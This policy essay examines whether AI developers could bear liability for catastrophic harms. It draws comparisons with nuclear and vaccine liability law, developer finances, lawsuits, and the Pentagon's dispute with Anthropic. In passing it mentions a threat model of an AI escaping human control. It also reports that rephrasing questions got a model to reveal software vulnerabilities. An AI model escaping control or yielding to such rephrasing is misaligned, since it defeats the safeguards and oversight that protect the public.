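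Suppose analysts find a one-in-a-million chance that a launch does at least $50 million of damage to the public, a one-in-ten-million chance of at least $200 million, and a one-in-a-billion chance of at least $5 billion. The maximum probable loss is then $200 million. The FAA leaves out the $5 billion accident because it is too unlikely.

The launch company must then carry insurance for the maximum probable loss, or show that it can pay another way. The required coverage for claims by the public is capped at $500 million, or at the most the world insurance market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. A separate requirement for government property is capped at $100 million. Above the required insurance, the federal government covers the public's claims up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. PolicyRisk, an unofficial summary of the rules, puts that federal layer at about $3.4 billion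 after inflation and notes that Congress would have to appropriate the money first. On those figures, a launch that needed the full $500 million of insurance would have about $3.9 billion of coverage for the public's claims.

The FAA normally has 90 days to produce its figure once the company has supplied the necessary information. The FAA's *CSLCA Section102 Report to Congress* (2021) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the FAA review its method and reassess it periodically. If the estimate is too low, the company buys too little insurance and the government starts paying sooner.

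This method would be hard to apply to AI. A launch happens at a known place and time, the rocket carries a known amount of fuel, and analysts can count the people and buildings under its path. A developer may serve one model to hundreds of millions of people for months, so a regulator would first have to decide what counts as the event.

A probability cutoff also gives a usable figure only if the worst outcomes are rarer than the cutoff. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). That was one person's judgment about the technology as a whole, so it can't serve as the risk of a single model. But even if a single model's risk were 100,000 times smaller, extinction would still be more likely than the FAA's one-in-ten-million cutoff, and the maximum probable loss would have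 no upper bound. A regulator could get a finite number by choosing a higher cutoff, but that would leave out the outcomes that worry many AI researchers most.

### The figures that exist

The most direct attempt is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the AIUC-led study that also examined insurers' silent cover. Its contributors, who include people from RAND and the risk modeler Moody's Analytics, warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The $100 billion figure is illustrative. They recommend that risk modelers start building formal AI catastrophe scenarios, each with a defined event and an estimate of the probable maximum loss. Given their insurance experience, they presumably would not have asked for such scenarios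 if good ones already existed.

The step from $100 billion to several trillion also needs more support. The study's main historical example is the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. It puts the deaths and property damage at $56 billion in 2026 dollars, and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion. That total is less than three times the direct loss, whereas the AI illustration requires a multiple of 20 or more. The study also cites models of cyber catastrophes in which lost output reaches the trillions, and these support the claim better than September 11 does.

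In the earlier paper on regulation by insurance, Trout asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion judgment rather than estimating AI losses. Trout chose that amount because it seemed to be about the most liability cover any company can buy, so it reflects insurers' capacity rather than how much damage AI could do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) offers illustrative liability scenarios for AI agents across whole industries. Its example of an extreme financial loss is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million when its automated system sent out erroneous orders. That loss was real, but the money was mostly the firm's own, and the amount is tiny compared with the catastrophes that developers themselves warn about.

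Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published much larger numbers for related risks. Lloyd's (2023) modeled a hypothetical cyberattack on a major financial payments system and put the possible loss to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The Lloyd's *Human pandemic scenario*, built with Cambridge researchers, estimates losses from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, with an average of $13.6 trillion. The modelers multiplied the losses by their probabilities to get an expected loss of $396 billion, which implies about a 3% chance of such a pandemic over five years.

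For both scenarios, according to Lloyd's *Research methodology*, the model starts from a forecast of economic growth, applies a shock, and measures the gap between the two paths over five years. An AI system could help cause either disaster, so these numbers give some idea of the possible scale. But they don't estimate how likely AI is to cause one, and they measure lost output, not legal damages. American courts generally don't make a defendant compensate strangers who lost business but suffered no injury or property damage. A company that caused a $3.5 trillion slowdown might therefore owe only a fraction of it. WASH-740 was closer to what Congress needed, because it counted deaths, injuries and damaged property.

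Companies that model catastrophes for insurers have so far treated AI mainly as a factor that makes existing kinds of cyber loss more frequent. The modeling firm CyberCube reviewed its assumptions after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld the model from public release because of its hacking ability. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives a 25% chance that cyber insurers' claims in a year exceed their plans by 10% of premiums, a 10% chance that they exceed them by 20%, and a low single-digit chance that they exceed them by 30%. For an insurer with $1 billion in premiums, 30% would be an extra $300 million in claims. Insurers had a year like that in 2019, when ransomware spread, so CyberCube is forecasting a bad year rather than a catastrophe.

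The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?* similarly suggests that actuaries revisit how often they expect attacks. It puts insured ransomware losses at $500 million in 2019 and eight to twelve times that by 2025. The trade publication Artemis reported in April 2026 that CyberCube itself had called on modelers to add AI-specific dynamics, since many insured businesses could come to depend on the same few model providers.

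### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses similar thresholds, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

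These numbers mark how serious a risk must be for a legal duty to apply. An incident that does $1.1 billion of damage and one that does $1 trillion both qualify, so the threshold doesn't indicate how large the worst loss could be. It also doesn't measure how likely either incident is. A legislature can choose $1 billion without modeling any accident.

Nuclear law has used both damage estimates and severity thresholds. WASH-740 estimated how much damage an accident could do, while a rule Congress added in 1966 requires companies to give up most of their legal defenses only if an accident is serious enough. For AI, legislators have so far written only thresholds. The $1 billion figure is one of these, not an official estimate of the worst AI loss, so it doesn't show that a $1 billion cap would compensate most victims of a catastrophe.

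### Why AI is hard to estimate

AI has no record of catastrophic accidents from which to calculate a rate. Analysts of extreme cyberattacks have a similar problem. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* explains that past losses are a poor guide because attack tools change quickly and victims sometimes hide what happened, so many studies use hypothetical scenarios instead. A scenario can show how a disaster would spread and what it would cost, but analysts still have to estimate its probability mostly by judgment.

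The models also change faster than anyone can study them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so an estimate that took a year to prepare would describe systems several generations old. It also isn't always clear whether a new capability makes the worst case better or worse. Attackers could use a model like Mythos to find unknown flaws in software, but Mozilla used it to help fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

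Human misuse makes the developer's share of a loss especially difficult to estimate. WASH-740 described an accident, whereas an AI-assisted pandemic would depend on how many people wanted to start one, whether they could get the materials, and how much the AI added to what they could have learned elsewhere. The total harm is easier to estimate. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone. Nobody has a comparably good way to estimate how much a particular model would raise the chance of another pandemic.

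One flaw could also cause losses at many businesses at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to the same study. The study also gives reasons why these businesses might not all fail. Many software companies keep a second provider's model as a backup, each provider runs several kinds of model with different weaknesses, and developers patch flaws quickly. These protections would help less if the failures came from agents reacting to one another, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes. The study's guess is that no more than 50 people in the world research such failures full-time.

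No payment could make good the most extreme harms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." An estimate of legal liability can leave out extinction because nobody would be left to bring a claim or collect on one, but a government deciding whether to allow the activity has to consider it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, similarly point out that Price-Anderson's cap on what a company owes does nothing to limit the harm itself. If Congress looked only at the liability estimate, it could mistake the harms that courts can put a price on for the full risk.

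### Nuclear losses were also estimated in advance

Nobody had seen a serious accident at a commercial reactor in 1957 either, but analysts still produced a number that Congress could use. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with "remarkable accuracy" despite very little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. This is good evidence that experts can learn to judge a new technology before claims accumulate. It is weaker evidence that they can judge the very worst case, because no US reactor accident has come close to testing WASH-740's estimate, and insurers who are right about small incidents could still be badly wrong about a meltdown.

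WASH-740's analysts could start from the radioactive material in a reactor of a given size and use physics to calculate how the wind would carry it to people nearby. Kierans and colleagues regard nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but they concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

Still, the reply seems right for some kinds of AI disaster. In 1957, WASH-740 gave a useful estimate of the damage from an accident without settling how likely one was. Analysts could do the same for an AI-assisted attack on a payments system or the release of a dangerous virus, because Lloyd's and others have already modeled the consequences of such events. They would need to convert lost output into injuries and property damage, and state how much of the blame they assign to the AI. The result would be crude, as WASH-740's was. For an AI system that escapes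 human control and pursues its own goals, analysts have no similar event to work from, and a dollar figure would be close to a guess.

The larger difference may be that a congressional committee asked for the nuclear estimate. Governments have begun to take some interest in AI scenarios. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reported in October that finance ministers had approved exercises to rehearse frontier AI incidents, with scenarios much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers already model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that the US government could get an AI estimate largely through an existing process. Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office has terrorism insurers model the losses from one particular attack, and it could choose an attack that uses AI. Congress would then have a dollar figure from the companies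 it might later ask to provide the cover, though only for that attack.

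## Could lawsuits make frontier AI not worth selling?

How much a worst-case loss matters to a company depends mainly on what it would give up by leaving the business. The makers of the DTP vaccine faced large legal claims over a product that brought in little revenue, and they had plenty of other drugs to sell. By contrast, lawsuits have so far cost the leading AI developers little relative to their current sales, and Anthropic and OpenAI have almost nothing to sell besides AI. A catastrophe could still bankrupt either company, but their owners would probably expect to lose more by quitting beforehand than by taking the risk.

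### Exposure compared with earnings

The DTP vaccine sold at a wide margin over its production cost. During the 1984 shortage, a congressman asked Lederle's president, Robert Johnson, why a dose that cost 20 cents to make sold for $2.80. Johnson answered that the price also had to cover expansion, research and liability, and put liability at "say 30-40% of the sales," according to the Pink Sheet.

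Lederle estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, a figure the US Supreme Court later repeated. Plaintiffs in the 1984 DTP suits claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales of the vaccine, according to Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Johnson's 30% to 40% was probably closer to the yearly cost, since plaintiffs rarely collect all they ask for and suits take years to resolve. But a manager deciding whether to keep selling the vaccine also had to consider the larger figures.

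Lederle passed this cost on to its customers, and its price reached $11.40 a dose in 1986. The company then cut the price four times, to $5.41 excluding the new federal tax. The Pink Sheet reported that Lederle attributed every cut to the decline in lawsuits and the compensation program.

The makers of swine flu vaccine had less room to do this in 1976. Officials assumed the manufacturers would supply it for a fee close to cost, according to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985). The government took over the liability and eventually paid claimants more than $73 million, less than $2 for each of the 45 million people vaccinated. That was a small sum for a national health program, but a company earning almost nothing on each dose couldn't have paid it.

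Vaccine makers also had trouble predicting how courts would rule. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against Wyeth over a girl's polio, even though the leaflet packed with the vaccine had warned of the risk and experts had testified that the virus was probably a natural strain rather than the vaccine's. The National Research Council thought a skeptical lawyer could conclude from such cases that manufacturers were "going to pay, one way or the other."

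A company with other businesses has more reason to stop selling a risky product, because a large enough judgment could take those businesses too. Suppose a company is worth W, a share s of that value comes from the risky product, and selling it brings a probability p of a judgment that wipes out the whole company. The owners can expect (1 − p)W if the company keeps selling and (1 − s)W if it stops, so they do better by stopping when p is greater than s. A company that gets 4% of its value from the product should therefore drop it once the chance of ruin passes 4%, while a company that gets 80% of its value from the product should keep selling until that chance passes 80%.

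General Electric and Westinghouse had many products besides reactors, so their s was low, but the rule still doesn't fully explain why reactor companies refused to go ahead. Experts told the AEC that the odds of a worst-case accident were one in a million per reactor per year. At those odds, 100 reactors running for 40 years would have had about a 0.4% chance of one. General Electric presumably hoped that reactors would add more than 0.4% to its value, so either it didn't trust the odds or it was partly bargaining.

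### What the developers earn and own

Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported, and $17 billion in the third quarter. It made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), largely because it had to buy computing power at short notice. Excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, its adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

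Almost none of Anthropic's first-half net loss of $80.7 billion was money spent. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If an investor lends $1 billion on a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion, and the shares then triple in value, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion. Accounting rules can require it to record the extra $2 billion as an expense, even though no cash has left the company. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to this kind of revaluation and notes that Anthropic's cash flow in the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. Revaluations also accounted for $21.9 billion of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss.

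In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to a group of technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Together with the $131 billion it already had, that makes about $249 billion, before subtracting the costs of the sale and whatever it has spent since. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

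OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). By the end of September, its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion. The gap between its revenue and Anthropic's is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts what customers buy from it through cloud providers, whereas OpenAI leaves out its partners' cut of some sales. Investors still expect large profits eventually. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

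Google looks more like General Electric in 1957. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported about $100 billion of profit for 2024, mostly from advertising, and would still be enormous if it stopped selling frontier models. It would also keep some AI income from supplying computing power to Anthropic. Google's s is therefore much lower than Anthropic's, though probably higher than an estimate based only on its AI sales, since people who can't get AI from Google may also search elsewhere.

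### The old ratios at today's scale

Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion a year. The table applies the three DTP ratios to that figure.

| Measure of legal exposure | DTP vaccine, mid-1980s | Same ratio for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Potential liability, as Lederle estimated it | 200 times annual sales | About $13.6 trillion |
| Damages claimed in the 1984 suits | More than 20 times annual sales | More than $1.3 trillion |
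| Liability costs, as Lederle's president described them | 30% to 40% of sales | $20 billion to $27 billion a year |

A liability of $13.6 trillion would be about nine times Anthropic's market value. The average loss in Lloyd's pandemic scenario is also $13.6 trillion, though that figure measures lost output, not legal damages. So Anthropic could face the ratio Lederle feared only after one of the worst disasters anyone has modeled.

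The bottom row shows a more realistic way lawsuits could hurt a developer. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $10 billion at an annual rate, so yearly legal costs of $20 billion or more would turn it into a loss. Lederle covered its legal costs by raising its price, but it was the only commercial seller left. Anthropic has close competitors, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. It would have trouble passing its legal costs on to customers unless its rivals faced similar suits and raised their prices too.

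The nuclear comparison gives a smaller number. WASH-740's estimate of $7 billion in property damage comes to about $62 billion in 2019 dollars at the rate Arceneaux and colleagues used, and roughly $80 billion after inflation since then. Anthropic could pay that with about a third of its money. General Electric could not have done anything similar in 1957, when $7 billion was well above its annual sales of about $4.3 billion.

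If Anthropic stopped selling AI and somehow kept all its cash, its owners would have about $250 billion instead of $1.5 trillion. That makes s about 83%, so on the simple rule they should keep selling unless the chance of a ruinous judgment exceeds 83%. The market may be overvaluing the company, but even at a value of $500 billion, the owners should accept a chance of ruin of up to 50%.

### The lawsuits so far

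The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in September 2025 to settle a copyright lawsuit. That was more than its revenue for the quarter, about $1.4 billion, and it kept selling AI. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, but US copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. At that maximum, Anthropic would have owed $75 billion, more than 13 times its annual sales at the time.

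This is the closest any of these suits has come to the DTP ratios, but Anthropic's sales have since grown, and the same $75 billion would now be only slightly more than its annual sales. Similar cases continue against other developers. Authors Alliance, a writers' group, reported in November 2026 that the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending.

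Suits over deaths look more like the DTP suits, because families bring them over injuries they blame on a widely used product. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought seven more suits against OpenAI in one day that November, some over suicides and others over psychological harm. Plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, and its effect can be hard to separate from everything else in the person's life. DTP plaintiffs had similar trouble proving that a vaccine caused a child's disability, but large numbers of them still sued.

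OpenAI could afford even a wave of lawsuits as large as the DTP one. If 200 new plaintiffs sued it every year and each eventually collected $10 million, the cost would be $2 billion a year, or 4% of its annualized revenue. To reach the 30% to 40% that Lederle described, OpenAI would have to pay 1,500 to 2,000 awards of that size a year. A much smaller company could afford fewer awards, and Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 while facing suits over the deaths of minors.

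The number of suits could still grow quickly, as it did for DTP. AI chatbots have far more users than the DTP vaccine had recipients, and Meta already faces thousands of claims over social media addiction. A court decision like *Reyes*, which made it easier to hold a manufacturer liable, could raise lawyers' estimates of what an AI case is worth.

Lawsuits can also threaten developers with a court order to stop work. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law against unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). That law generally lets private plaintiffs win court orders and the return of their money, but not damages. A company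 can't pay to avoid an order to stop, and a cap on damages like the one in Price-Anderson wouldn't protect it. Developers that fear this kind of suit would need a different liability shield.

### When a company can't pay

A catastrophe could produce claims far beyond any of these. Victims could collect only Anthropic's remaining cash and whatever a buyer would pay for its models, equipment and customer contracts after the accident, which might not be much more than $250 billion. The owners would lose shares that were worth $1.5 trillion before the accident, so they have reason to prevent accidents considerably larger than the company could pay for. Once the harm passes $1.5 trillion, a worse accident would cost them nothing extra.

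In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this weakens deterrence. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%, saving society an expected $50 billion. Under strict liability, a company that can lose at most $1.5 trillion would save only $7.5 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the precaution. Shavell also argued that such companies take on too much risky activity and have too little reason to buy insurance.

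The result can be better if the company is liable only when it was careless. In the same example, if courts would treat the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing, while one that skips it faces an expected loss of $15 billion (1% of $1.5 trillion), so spending $10 billion on the precaution is worthwhile. This depends on courts knowing which precautions a developer should have taken, which is difficult when the developer understands its models better than anyone outside. The advantage also disappears when the company's assets are small enough. With only $250 billion to lose, a company that skipped the precaution would face an expected loss of $2.5 billion, so it would again skip it.

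So the threat of a truly enormous judgment gives a developer less reason to leave the market than the headline number suggests.

### How spending commitments could make a rich company fragile

The best reason to take developers' legal exposure more seriously is that they have already committed much of their money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic estimates that other computing deals without fixed amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

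Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of this in the year after September 30, 2026, slightly more than its current annual sales. Scheduled payments from then until the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, so the company is counting on much more growth.

Suppose a serious incident halved Anthropic's sales to $34 billion a year and they stayed there. Before salaries and other costs, it would pay its suppliers $36 billion more than it earned in the first year and about $82 billion more in each year after that. Its $249 billion would run out in the first half of 2030, even if no plaintiff won anything. An $80 billion judgment, which looked affordable earlier, would bring that date forward by about a year, so the loss of customers would do much more damage than the judgment.

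The suppliers would also compete with victims for whatever remained. For example, a bankrupt Anthropic might have $250 billion to cover $500 billion of claims from victims and $250 billion from suppliers for broken contracts. If the money were divided in proportion to claims, everyone would get about 33 cents on the dollar. The victims would collect about $167 billion instead of the $250 billion they would have received without the suppliers' claims.

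Two things make this outcome less likely. About $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or unmet conditions. Google's and Broadcom's leases make up nearly a third of the total, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). Both companies also bought Anthropic shares in November, so they would lose on both the leases and the shares if Anthropic failed, and might prefer to renegotiate.

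The commitments also make leaving the business more expensive. Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts require it to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, so it would still owe that money after it stopped selling AI. Its owners would therefore keep less than the $250 billion assumed in the earlier calculation. These contracts make it easier for a lawsuit to bankrupt Anthropic, but they also reduce what it would gain by quitting before that happened.

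OpenAI depends more on its investors. The $11 billion it had raised in the first part of its latest funding round roughly equals its adjusted operating loss for one quarter. A large lawsuit might make investors reluctant to fund the next few quarters, long before any court awarded damages.

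## Has the government declared frontier AI something the country must have?

If a developer did threaten to quit, the government would have reason to offer it a liability shield only if losing its product looked worse than granting the shield. Since 2025 the US government has repeatedly said it wants the country to lead the world in AI, but it hasn't committed to any one company's models. In 2026 the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models in a little over six months.

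### What a declared need looked like before

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 listed among its purposes a program to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy. Congress had decided that private companies would build the reactors, so when General Electric and other companies refused to go ahead without a limit on liability, they were refusing to carry out a federal policy.

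The commitment to vaccines was mostly in state law. By the early 1980s every state required children to have certain vaccines before starting school, with some exemptions. A state that ran out of vaccine would have had to suspend its rule or keep healthy children out of school. Officials also expected outbreaks if vaccination rates fell.

In both the nuclear and vaccine cases, the government had adopted a policy that would visibly fail if private firms stopped supplying the product. That is a stronger commitment than calling an industry important, which requires nothing further of a government.

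### What the government has declared about AI

In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, described a race for global dominance in AI. In November 2025 another order started the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Congress had set a milder goal in 2020, when it passed a law to ensure continued US leadership in AI research.

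These statements set a goal of national leadership in AI. If Anthropic closed and OpenAI and Google stayed ahead of their Chinese rivals, the United States would still lead. The goal greatly raises the cost of losing every frontier developer, but it adds much less to R, the cost in the earlier test of replacing or doing without a single maker.

The argument from competition with China does make the best developers somewhat more important. A state could meet its vaccination target with any licensed vaccine, but a country that wants to lead in AI needs better models than its rivals have. However, the Action Plan also encouraged open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continued help. It recommended that the Pentagon arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which would be useful whichever company's model the military used.

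The government's purchases have followed a similar pattern. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got contracts of the same size that summer. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount on Anthropic in a year, that would have been about 0.3% of the company's current annual sales.

The military has used AI in operations as well as for office work. US forces used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. They also used it in the Iran campaign through the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that helps commanders find and rank targets. So some military operations came to depend on a particular company's product, and the government soon had to find out how heavily they depended on it.

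### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon originally accepted these terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

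Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that the restrictions left too much gray area, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate over individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block one. The official was willing to end the partnership but said the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement."

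On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to back down. Otherwise, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some other agencies to phase it out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, in a post that ExecutiveGov quoted.

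The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Hegseth announced a broader ban that would stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no authority to impose it.

The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again in August, when she found that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her August ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic outside the contract for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

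The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law. In April it declined to pause the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

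This dispute is the best evidence so far of what the US government does when a frontier developer refuses its terms, even though Anthropic wasn't asking for protection from lawsuits and was willing to keep supplying Claude for most purposes. The government threatened Anthropic, without offering it anything to change its mind, and then bought from other companies.

### How hard it was to replace Claude

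Replacing Claude, the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, was difficult. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran. McNamee reports in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing The Washington Post, that the military kept using Claude in the meantime. Part of the delay came from the Pentagon's own security reviews, which a new model must pass before it can run on a classified system. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes "months and months and months."

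On June 15 the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10 and that the rest was due to follow by the end of the month. He said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model," whichever company made it (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

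The replacements came from companies the Pentagon already dealt with. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI portal, at the end of August.

Michael had a strong incentive to make the move sound easy, and the 90% figure measures how much work had moved, not how well the new models did it. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they link to about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, before most of the move had happened. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed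 missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the remark is weak evidence that Claude itself was hard to match.

Better evidence of dependence comes from Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Federal agencies were asking for it in June, months after Trump had told them to stop using Anthropic's products (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of the supply chain dispute with Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning at the time that frontier AI could soon speed up cyberattacks. An agency that has to defend networks against the best hacking model may well need that model, at least until another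 company catches up. Michael thought the lead among AI companies changed every month, "maybe every week," so the need might not last long.

The Pentagon chose to reduce its dependence on Anthropic, and was much less dependent in September than in February. It could make that choice because it had several suppliers with finished products, which public health officials did not have during the 1984 vaccine shortage.

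### The export control on Anthropic's newest models

On June 12 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Export controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad, but a model available over the internet has foreign users everywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic presumably couldn't exclude foreign users quickly enough to keep serving everyone else.

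According to media reports that Roytburg describes, the order followed tests by researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. They found that rephrasing a question could get Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities, and took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Chris Wysopal, one of the signers, pointed out that companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so removing them hurts defenders as well as attackers.

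The order makes sense only if the government considers frontier AI strategically important. But if the government couldn't do without these two models, it would probably have been slower to force them offline over a disputed flaw.

The control doesn't seem to have done Anthropic lasting damage, since its revenue grew 45% the following quarter. It could still work against the goal of American leadership. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might turn to domestic suppliers, which China has and Europe mostly lacks.

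### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. A president who needs a product from an unwilling company may be able to order it under this Act instead of persuading the company with a liability shield.

The strongest powers are in Title I, which lets the president require a company to fill a government order before any other. If Anthropic were short of computing power, it would have to answer the military's requests before its other customers'. According to Rozenshtein, this power is well established, and the government uses it regularly. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want and control how it distributes its products. Courts have barely tested these broader powers. A person who willfully refuses a Title I order can face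 a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prospect of prison might persuade its executives to comply.

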